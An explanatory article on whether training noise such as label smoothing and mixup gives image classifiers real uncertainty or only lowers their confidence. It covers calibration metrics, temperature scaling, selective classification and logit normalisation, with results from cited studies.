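# Does training noise give neural networks honest uncertainty or only the appearance of it?

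## What confidence, calibration and training noise are

In machine learning, calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match the share of those answers that are right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and eighty of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration matters when people act on the model's confidence as well as its answer, for instance when a hospital sends a scan to a doctor because the software's confidence was low.

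Training noise is disturbance that engineers deliberately add while a neural network learns. They soften the labels, mix or distort the inputs, or switch off parts of the network at random. They usually do this to improve accuracy on new data, but many of these methods also bring confidence closer to accuracy on average. The noise may do this by lowering confidence where the network is more likely to be wrong, which is honest uncertainty. Or it may lower all confidence by a similar amount, which is cosmetic calibration. This corrects an overconfident model's average confidence but separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

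### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. For every class the network computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. For example, logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and people read that probability, here 0.83, as its confidence.

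Confidence can be read as the probability of being right because training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the correct class. The expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of the classes for each input. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates this standard result. A network that reached this minimum would be right 83% of the time when its confidence was 0.83. But real training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples, and a large network can classify nearly all of them correctly. It can then lower the loss further by raising its confidence on those examples, since few errors remain for which higher confidence would increase the loss.

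### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level p, the answers given with confidence p are right with probability p. No finite data set can check every level separately. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the n predictions into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compares averages:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. The choice of bins can change the result, especially on a small test set (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

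The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), computed without bins. Lower scores are better. A second version compares the probabilities of all classes with the label. Both are proper scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

The ECE made overconfidence a common concern. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that the more accurate networks of 2017 were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, an older five-layer design. In one training run, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test data. Guo and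 colleagues link the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation (the restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but do not claim to have shown the cause.

Neural networks are no longer always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 0.094. Noise that only lowers confidence would worsen the calibration of such a model. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) still describes a general tendency for models to be better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and to become overconfident later.

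The standard way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example above become 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. Engineers choose T after training by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled examples that the network has not seen. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Because temperature scaling also takes little computation, it is the baseline that any noise method has to beat. If noise during training achieves no more than this division, it has not added any information about the network's errors.

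### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models sort the same cases into four classes and give identical answers, 80% of them right. They differ only in their confidence. Model A always gives 0.80. Model B gives 0.98 on three quarters of the cases and 0.26 on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Model C always gives 0.95.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Ranking of errors |
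|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on every case | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.98 on 75% of cases, 0.26 on 25% | 0 | 0.0628 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.95 on every case | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A and B both have a perfect ECE, but only B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and 185 of them are among the 250 low-confidence cases.

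The difference shows in selective classification, where a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines coverage as the share of cases the system accepts, and risk as the average loss on those cases, which is usually the error rate. With a threshold of 0.5, B has a coverage of 75% and a risk of 2%. A and C accept either all cases or none at any threshold. Discarding a quarter of their cases at random leaves the risk at 20%. Ranking the cases perfectly would bring the risk to zero at 75% coverage, because 80% of the answers are right and the system would accept those first. How much the gap between A and B matters in practice depends on how harmful errors and refusals are.

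Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an identity that shows where the difference arises. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

- miscalibration, the squared gap between a confidence and the accuracy at that confidence;
- grouping loss, the price of giving one confidence to cases with different chances of being right;
- the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses everything the input shows.

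If the inputs reveal only which of B's two groups a case belongs to, C's score of 0.1825 is the sum of 0.0225 for miscalibration, 0.0972 for grouping loss and 0.0628 for what remains. A's score has the same parts except miscalibration, and B's score is only the 0.0628.

Recalibration after training removes the miscalibration but cannot reduce the grouping loss. If C spreads its remaining 0.05 evenly over the other three classes, a temperature of about 1.63 lowers every 0.95 to 0.80, and C becomes A. No function of C's confidence can turn C into B, because that confidence is the same for every case and so doesn't show which cases are hard.

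Chidambaram and Ge (2024) built a real counterpart to Model A in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They took a widely used image model with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 10,000 images. They then used that figure as the confidence for every answer and tested the result on 40,000 other images. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, well below the 0.026 that temperature scaling reached. But the Brier score over all classes worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, and the cross-entropy more than doubled. On accuracy and ECE alone, this trick would have ranked above every serious method in the comparison. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential calibration studies, including early work on mixup and on language models, reported little besides accuracy and ECE.

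Temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, because the softmax depends on all the logits and not only the largest. For example, a case with probabilities 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 ranks above one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but at T = 2 their confidences become 0.47 and 0.52, and the order flips. Such changes have little effect in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, applied temperature scaling to three networks on CIFAR-100. The ECE improved each time, but the distance from a perfect ordering hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance more, because averaging can reorder cases.

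### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A model's confidence can be low for two reasons. Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a blurred digit that some experts would read as a 1 and others as a 7. Other inputs are unfamiliar, and a model that had learned more would classify them easily. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the usual names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Under the criterion in *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact probability of every class for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible.

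The common textbook claim that more data removes epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty needs qualification. Measuring a further feature, such as a second image of the same digit, can resolve what looked like pure chance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case of missing knowledge that more of the same data never reduces. All the training inputs are 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A million more examples at 0 would give no information about the bit, but one example at 1 would determine it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few, since researchers have used the two words for several distinct quantities.

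Young's example also shows a limit of expressing confidence as a single number. The right confidence is 0.5 at both inputs, but at input 0 this is because the label is a coin flip, and at input 1 it is because the model has seen no data there. A user therefore cannot tell from a well-calibrated confidence alone whether to collect more data or accept the uncertainty.

### Where noise enters training

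Training noise is added deliberately, unlike errors already in the data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and sorts deliberate noise by where it acts. The table follows that scheme and adds warm-up training on random noise, which takes place before the network is trained on any real data.

| Place | What the engineer disturbs | Example |
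|---|---|---|
| Labels | The target probabilities | Label smoothing, which gives every class a small share |
| Inputs | The image or other data | Random crops, flips and added random values |
| Inputs and labels together | Both, by the same weights | Mixup, which averages two examples |
| Activations | The signals between layers | Dropout, which sets random units to zero |
| Weights | The strengths of the connections | DropConnect, which removes random connections |
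| Starting state | The weights with which real training begins | Warm-up on random inputs with random labels |

Their study also includes two other variants. One adds noise to the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, and the other shrinks and disturbs the weights at intervals during training. Label smoothing is noise only in a loose sense, because its usual form adds the same constant to every target and involves no randomness.

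In most of these methods the noise stops when training ends, so it can influence the finished network's confidence only through its effect on the weights. Some Bayesian uses of dropout instead keep the noise on at prediction time and average over many random runs. Experiments are needed to determine whether weights trained with noise carry better information about the network's errors or merely produce smaller logits.

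### Four tests of a confidence

Four questions help to tell honest uncertainty from cosmetic calibration. Each requires different evidence, and a method can satisfy one but not another.

1. Does confidence match frequency? The ECE measures this. Models A and B pass, and C fails.

2. Does confidence rank errors? The AUROC and the risk at a given coverage answer this, and here only B does well. The Brier score reacts to both matching and ranking, so an improvement in it does not show which of the two got better.

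3. Does the match hold under distribution shift, that is, when the data in use differ from the training data? The shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues study include a new scanner, a different patient population, a change in how common a disease is, and a new location for wildlife cameras. Suppose that B's hard cases grow from a quarter of the total to half. Accuracy drops to 62%. B's mean confidence drops to 0.62 with it, while A still gives 0.80 and is now off by 0.18. B has no guarantee either: if a new scanner makes its 0.98 cases harder without changing their confidence, B becomes overconfident.

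4. Does confidence depend on what the model has learned? One way to find out is to withhold part of the training data and see whether confidence falls on the inputs that the missing part would have covered. Another is to keep the data fixed and change the strength of the noise. If confidence moves while the pattern of errors stays put, the setting controls the number and knowledge does not.

The fourth question also applies to well-regarded methods. Engineers often train several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge. Young proves that, in a simplified setting where the networks fit their training data exactly, the variance among them is leftover noise from the starting weights and is proportional to the square of a scale the engineer sets. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, even though the networks have seen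 the same data.

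## Label smoothing and the ranking of errors

Label smoothing changes the targets that a classifier learns from. An ordinary training label gives probability 1 to the labelled class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target for class k becomes

sₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The share is the same for every image, whereas soft labels based on disagreement between people depend on how ambiguous the image is.

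Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make an image classifier more accurate, and it became common in training recipes. The gains in accuracy are usually small. For Szegedy's original network, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists an ImageNet error of 23.1% without smoothing and 22.8% with it.

### What a perfectly fitted network would learn

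Let pₖ be the true probability of class k for a given input, and qₖ the probability that the network gives it. Over many cases with that input, the average smoothed target is (1 − α)pₖ + α/K. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the average target, just as with ordinary labels. A perfectly fitted network therefore learns

qₖ = (1 − α)pₖ + α/K

With α = 0.1 and K = 10, a probability of 1 becomes 0.91, 0.60 becomes 0.55 and 0.30 becomes 0.28. Differences between probabilities all shrink by a factor of 0.9, so the order stays the same. Anyone who knows α and K could recover the true probability as (qₖ − α/K)/(1 − α). A selective classifier would accept the same cases if its threshold moved by the same rule.

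This ideal network would be underconfident, because its answers at 0.91 confidence would always be right. Smoothing can therefore improve calibration only if the network would otherwise be overconfident and the reduction in confidence is about the right size. The engineer sets that size by choosing α. With 1,000 classes, a perfectly fitted network could be at most about 90% confident at α = 0.1, or 70% at α = 0.3.

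### Better calibration and tighter clusters

Müller and colleagues gave label smoothing its reputation for good calibration. They compared networks trained with and without smoothing, and also applied temperature scaling to the ones trained without it. The table gives the ECE in each case.

| Data and network | No smoothing | No smoothing, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
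| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Smoothing lowered the ECE each time, but temperature scaling lowered it slightly more. On the translation task, smoothing also gave worse cross-entropy at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried. But it improved translation quality by more than temperature scaling could account for, so it had some effect beyond lowering confidence.

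They looked for that effect in the network's last layer before the logits. They projected the activations of many images onto a plane, three classes at a time. Each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing, but smoothing drew its training images into a tight one, and the three tight clusters often formed a regular triangle.

The smoothed target explains this shape. A network can reproduce targets of 0.91 and 0.01 exactly only if the correct logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. An ordinary label doesn't fix this gap, so the correct logit can keep growing and the wrong logits can differ from one another. For example, a picture of one dog breed may score higher for a similar breed than for a fish.

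Those differences between wrong classes matter in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Müller and colleagues trained teachers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A teacher trained with dropout and ordinary labels had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

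Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carried about which training image the network had seen. For 600 images from two classes, the estimate first rose during training and then fell. With smoothing it fell further, and late in training it was only slightly above log 2, the value for a network whose outputs identify only an image's class. They concluded that smoothing "erases" information from the logits.

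That conclusion concerns training images, which a student learns from. On new CIFAR-100 images, the tight clusters spread out again towards the centre of the plane, and the network's confidence varied widely. A low ECE cannot show whether the network was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Selective classification with smoothed networks

Zhu and colleagues observed in 2022 that smoothing could make a classifier worse at rejecting its own errors, but they tested only one smoothing strength. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), Xia, Laurent and colleagues tested this more systematically. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on ImageNet, and a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. They varied only the smoothing strength,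 α, within each comparison. They left out mixup and similar methods, which also alter the labels, and used only simple image changes such as crops and flips.

For each network they drew a risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The table shows AURC in per cent and includes a smaller test, a DenseNet that Xia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100.

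| Network and data | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6.55 | 7.25 | 7.62 | 7.89 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 7.51 | 7.68 | 7.93 | 8.26 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.23 | 7.92 | 8.26 | 10.17 |

Smoothing raised the AURC in every case, and stronger smoothing nearly always raised it further. Lower accuracy cannot explain the ImageNet results, because smoothing reduced the ResNet's error from 23.0% to 22.6–22.7% and the transformer's from 25.9% to 25.0–25.3%.

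For a network with a 23% error rate, a perfect ordering would have an AURC of about 2.9%, and a random ordering would have one of 23%. The smoothed ResNet still ranks its errors far better than chance, but at α = 0.2 the gap between its AURC and that of a perfect ordering is about a third larger than without smoothing.

The damage is greatest among the most confident answers. If a user accepts an error rate of at most 1%, the ResNet trained without smoothing can answer 15.66% of the 40,000 test images, or about 6,260. With α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, coverage falls to 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.02%, or about 20, 24 and 8 images. Each smoothed network makes an error within its few dozen most confident answers, and its error rate never returns to 1% as coverage grows.

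This demanding target makes the difference look larger than the AURC does. A user who wants an answer for nearly every image would do slightly better with the smoothed network, because it makes fewer errors overall. Smoothing hurts users who rely on high confidence as a sign of safety. In one Cityscapes scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both labelled part of a pavement as road. The unsmoothed network gave those pixels low confidence compared with the rest of the image, while the smoothed one gave them some of its highest confidence.

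Xia and colleagues found a change in the same direction on data other than images. On a set of film reviews, smoothing lowered a text classifier's error from 12.7% to 12.2% but raised its AURC from 3.82% to 4.50%. The AURC also rose on two small tables of customer data, though the effect looked weaker and the curves were imprecise because so few errors remained. When they added sketches of the ImageNet classes to the test photographs, the smoothed ResNet accepted even more errors made with high confidence.

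### Why the order changes

The smoothed target preserves the order of the true probabilities, so the harm must come from how a real network learns that target. Xia and colleagues trace the harm to the gradients, the derivatives of the loss that determine how each training step changes the logits.

With ordinary labels, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the logit zₖ is

qₖ − pₖ

With smoothed labels it is

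qₖ − [(1 − α)pₖ + α/K]

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing alone:

α(pₖ − 1/K)

Training moves a logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so a positive value means an extra push downwards. The largest logit belongs to the class that the network gives as its answer, so for this logit p is the probability that the answer is right. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, the extra push is 0.09 if the answer is certain to be right, 0.05 if it has a 60% chance of being right, and −0.01 if it is certain to be wrong, in which case smoothing pushes the logit slightly up.

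The −α/K term is the same for every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the difference between cases comes from αp. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit most when the model's confident answer is likely to be correct.

This would do no harm in a perfectly fitted network, because two answers with the same confidence would have the same chance of being right and would get the same push. But real networks fit some inputs better than others. Suppose a network gives 0.90 to its answers on two images, but the first answer has a 95% chance of being right and the second only 40%. The extra push is 0.085 on the first and 0.03 on the second, so the better answer loses more confidence and falls below the worse one. The push is also proportional to α, which is consistent with stronger smoothing doing more damage.

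The calculation gives the same two extremes for actual training labels, with a push on the top logit of α(1 − 1/K) if the network's answer matches the label and −α/K if it does not. If a network classifies every training image correctly, its top logits all receive the same extra push. The imbalance can therefore arise only while the network still makes mistakes on its training data, and its effect on new images has to be measured.

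Xia and colleagues tested for this effect on images that the networks had not seen. They grouped predictions by confidence and compared the top logits of right and wrong answers within each group. In the ResNet-50 trained without smoothing, these logits were about equal. In the network trained with smoothing, wrong answers had higher top logits than right answers with the same confidence, as expected from the gradient argument. They found the same pattern in the other networks they tested.

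Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach the same derivative by a different route. They rewrite the extra loss from smoothing as

α(z_true − z̄)

where z_true is the logit of the labelled class and z̄ is the average of all the logits. If the network's answer is right, z_true is the largest logit, and the penalty holds it down. If the answer is wrong, the penalty lowers the logit of the correct class instead, which widens the gap to the wrong class above it. Zhou and colleagues call this second effect error amplification.

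One experiment separated the two effects by training DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with each part of the penalty alone. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. It was 75.98% with only the part that restrains the correct logit relative to smaller ones, and 73.63% and 73.69% with two versions of the error-amplifying part. The whole accuracy gain from smoothing thus came from the part that restrains the correct logit.

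Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit whether or not its class is correct, which removes the imbalance that Xia and colleagues describe. It reached 76.12% accuracy. These accuracies do not show whether the ranking of errors improves too, and finding out would require comparing risk-coverage curves.

### Recovering the order after training

If smoothed networks leave a trace of their errors in the height of the top logit, a different formula for confidence might make use of it. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had already found one that worked on many networks, though they did not know why some networks needed it. Their method, logit normalisation, replaces the softmax probability with

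max(zₖ − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|ʳ)^(1/r)

The formula subtracts the average logit, takes the largest result and divides it by a measure of the overall size of the logits. The engineer chooses the power r using labelled images that the network has not trained on, usually picking the value that gives the lowest AURC. The network's weights and answers stay the same.

Cattelan and Silva tested this and related methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers that others had already trained. The ranking of errors improved noticeably for 58 of them. For the other 26, the ordinary softmax confidence was already as good as anything they tried. EfficientNet-V2-XL, though very accurate, was originally one of the worst at ranking its errors, and its error rate stayed above 5% however many images a user rejected. After normalisation, it could answer 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

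The networks that gained most tended to be underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspected label smoothing and mixup, but they could not isolate a cause in networks that differed in many other ways. The controlled experiments of Xia and colleagues supply that evidence for smoothing. They applied normalisation to networks that differed only in α, with these results for the AURC in per cent:

| Network and data | No smoothing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, normalised |
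|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6.55 | 7.62 | 6.22 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 7.51 | 7.93 | 7.20 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.23 | 8.26 | 6.94 |

On ImageNet, normalisation recovered all the performance lost to label smoothing, and the smoothed networks ended ahead of the unsmoothed ones. The smoothed ResNet's coverage at a 1% error rate rose from 0.06% to 22.31%, compared with 15.66% for the unsmoothed one. Measured by AURC, normalisation recovered about four fifths of the lost performance on Cityscapes and about two thirds on CIFAR-100. It did little for the networks trained without smoothing and made some of them slightly worse.

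A hypothetical example with 1,000 classes shows how the formula can distinguish cases to which the softmax gives the same confidence. On one image, the top logit is 8 and all the others are 0. On another, the top logit is 10, a rival class has 8.76, and the rest are 0. The softmax gives the top class a confidence of 0.75 on both images. The remaining 0.25 is spread evenly over the other 999 classes on the first image, while most of it goes to the rival on the second.

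With r = 5, the normalised confidence is 1.00 for the first image and 0.92 for the second. Raising the logits to the fifth power makes the small ones negligible, so only another large logit lowers the result. The second image also has the higher top logit, and in smoothed networks, errors are more likely when the top logit is higher at the same softmax confidence. Xia and colleagues prove more generally that, for positive logits, adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the normalised confidence. In a network trained without smoothing, the size of the top logit does little to predict errors once the softmax confidence is known, so there is nothing for normalisation to correct.

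Temperature scaling can achieve part of this if the engineer chooses the temperature for ranking instead of calibration. Cattelan and Silva rescaled the AURC so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44 with the ordinary softmax. Choosing the temperature by cross-entropy, the usual method, lowered this to 0.35, and choosing it to minimise the AURC lowered it to 0.20. Normalisation reached 0.17. Rabanser and Papernot's networks hardly gained from temperature scaling, so the effect depends on the network. A low temperature makes the softmax depend mainly on the two largest logits, which helps most when a network spreads too much probability over implausible classes.

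These repairs use only the finished network's logits, so any information they recover must still have been there. On ImageNet, then, smoothing distorted the information about errors without destroying it. This is less clear for Cityscapes and CIFAR-100, where the repairs recovered only part of what was lost. Training may have destroyed the rest, or a formula with a single adjustable number may be too simple to extract it.

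This is compatible with the erasure that Müller and colleagues reported, because they measured a different kind of information. Training a student network requires information about how much each training image resembles each of the wrong classes. A selective classifier needs only a score that tends to be lower for new images it classifies wrongly. The logits can lose much of the information about resemblance and still provide such a score. Zhou and colleagues object that normalisation corrects the confidence but leaves the tight clusters unchanged, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the network's features for another task.

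Softmax confidence leaves out some information in other networks too. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a vision transformer with 768 features in its last layer reduces them all to one confidence. For any image, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that confidence almost unchanged. They added a second signal, the distance between an image's features and those of correctly classified training images from the predicted class. Combining the two signals improved the ranking of errors slightly, and most where the softmax ranked them poorly. For two versions of the same transformer, the AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in the one with the weaker softmax ranking and by 0.08 in the other.

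The normalised score is not a probability, so it can't be used directly as a calibrated confidence. Cattelan and Silva tested a version that turns the normalised logits into probabilities with a softmax. It ranked errors well but did not improve calibration much, and sometimes made it worse. A user who needs both good ranking and calibrated probabilities would have to fit a separate conversion from scores to probabilities.

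Choosing r also requires labelled images, though fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result on ImageNet. An engineer could instead use those images to fit a temperature to a network trained without smoothing, which gave a lower ECE than label smoothing in all three of Müller and colleagues' comparisons. That leaves little reason to use label smoothing for calibration. Better reasons to use it are the gain in accuracy and, on ImageNet, the lower risk after normalisation.

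## Mixup and image augmentation

Image augmentation means training on altered copies of the images in a data set. Most alterations keep the label, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after cropping or flipping. Mixup blends two images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. The resulting labels are soft, as in label smoothing, but the amount of softening varies between training images, depending on how much of each original is in the blend.

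### How mixup lowers confidence

Mixup takes two random training examples and averages their images and their labels with the same weight λ:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a cat picture and a dog picture like a double exposure. A pixel whose brightness is 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

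The training program repeatedly draws λ from a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α, which the engineer chooses. (This α is unrelated to the one in label smoothing.) At α = 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the larger of the two weights averages 0.75. Smaller values of α favour weights near 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, most blends consist almost entirely of one image, and the larger weight averages about 0.94.

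Mixup's labels are compatible with full confidence on ordinary images. An unblended image is the case λ = 1, where the formula gives its class the full probability, and a network that could judge λ perfectly would learn to do the same. But at α = 1, only one blend in ten gives either image a weight above 0.95, so the network rarely trains on anything close to an ordinary image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, explain the lower confidence with a decomposition that Carratino and colleagues had derived. Let xᵢ be the image with the larger weight, λ̄ the average of that weight, and x̄ and ȳ the average image and label of the whole training set. Then

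x̃ = x̄ + λ̄(xᵢ − x̄) + noise

ỹ = ȳ + λ̄(yᵢ − ȳ) + noise

where both noise terms average zero. With ten equally common classes and λ̄ = 0.75, the fixed part of the label is 0.775 for the image's class and 0.025 for each of the others. Label smoothing with a share of 0.25 gives exactly the same target. The fixed part of the image is the original, faded by a quarter towards the average image. A network that responds to an ordinary image much as it does to the faded version will therefore give it moderate confidence as well.

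### Mixup after temperature scaling

Engineers first used mixup to raise accuracy. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues then reported in *On Mixup Training* (2019) that it improved calibration on several image and text datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup with α = 0.4 lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.2%. With α = 1, accuracy was almost as high, but the ECE rose to 0.100 because the network had become underconfident.

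When they also blended the images but kept the full label of the nearer one, the calibration benefit disappeared, so it came from the soft labels rather than the greater variety of images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, later proved that mixup improves calibration for certain simple models with high-dimensional data.

One of the 2019 experiments suggests that mixup does more than lower confidence on all inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs and used AUROC to measure how well its confidence separated new photographs of those classes from other inputs. Mixup raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 for photographs of unfamiliar classes and from 0.73 to 0.96 for random noise. The gain on real photographs was small, and the experiment tested only one network design.

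Comparing raw ECEs favours any method that happens to lower an overconfident network's confidence by the right amount. Wang and colleagues therefore applied temperature scaling to networks trained with and without mixup, using four sizes of ResNet, four data sets and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% after it. The table gives their ResNet-50 results as ECE in per cent, before and after temperature scaling.

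| Data | Ordinary training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.67 → 0.87 | 1.89 → 1.03 | 13.7 → 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 → 0.79 | 2.22 → 1.07 | 11.5 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 → 2.41 | 6.63 → 1.87 | 7.44 → 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 → 1.23 | 7.51 → 1.28 | 7.44 → 1.65 |

Most differences after temperature scaling are well below one percentage point. Mild mixup still does better on CIFAR-100, but mixup's large advantages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have shrunk or disappeared. Temperature scaling can raise confidence as well as lower it, so it would have corrected underconfidence that was uniform across cases. The slightly higher error that remains suggests that mixup makes different cases need different corrections.

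To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained networks with separate parts of the mixup recipe. The next table shows the average change across the four networks, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training on CIFAR-100.

| Variant | Accuracy | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, α = 1 | +3.55 | +0.10 |
| Blended labels, original images | +1.50 | +1.56 |
| Faded images and smoothed labels, without the noise | −3.92 | +2.24 |
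| Blends within one class | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| Blended images, original labels | +0.18 | −0.53 |

Calibration was worst in the two variants with soft labels but no real blending and best in the two with ordinary labels, though those two lost the gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy that keeps both benefits. It blends the same two images twice, with different weights, and calculates the output for each original image from the network's outputs for the two blends. Suppose the first image has a weight of 0.8 in the first blend and 0.2 in the second. If outputs blend in the same proportions as images, the first image's own output is (0.8 × first output − 0.2 × second output) / 0.6. Training then compares this recovered output with the image's ordinary label. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 3.4 points over ordinary training, and the ECE after temperature scaling fell by 0.5.

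Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, confirmed the reversal with a ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training before temperature scaling (2.20% against 4.30%) but a higher one afterward (1.47% against 0.58%). CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. They also reran the remedy of Wang and colleagues, which did not beat ordinary training on either dataset after scaling. Its ECE was 0.93% on CIFAR-10, against 0.58% for ordinary training, and 2.39% on CIFAR-100, against 1.82%.

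Bouniot and colleagues blame mixup's calibration problems on blends of very different images. A blend of two distant images may resemble neither class, or may even resemble a third, and then the blended label is wrong. They prove that the chance of a wrong label has a lower bound that grows with the distance between the two classes. In an experiment, mixing only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than mixing only pairs further apart.

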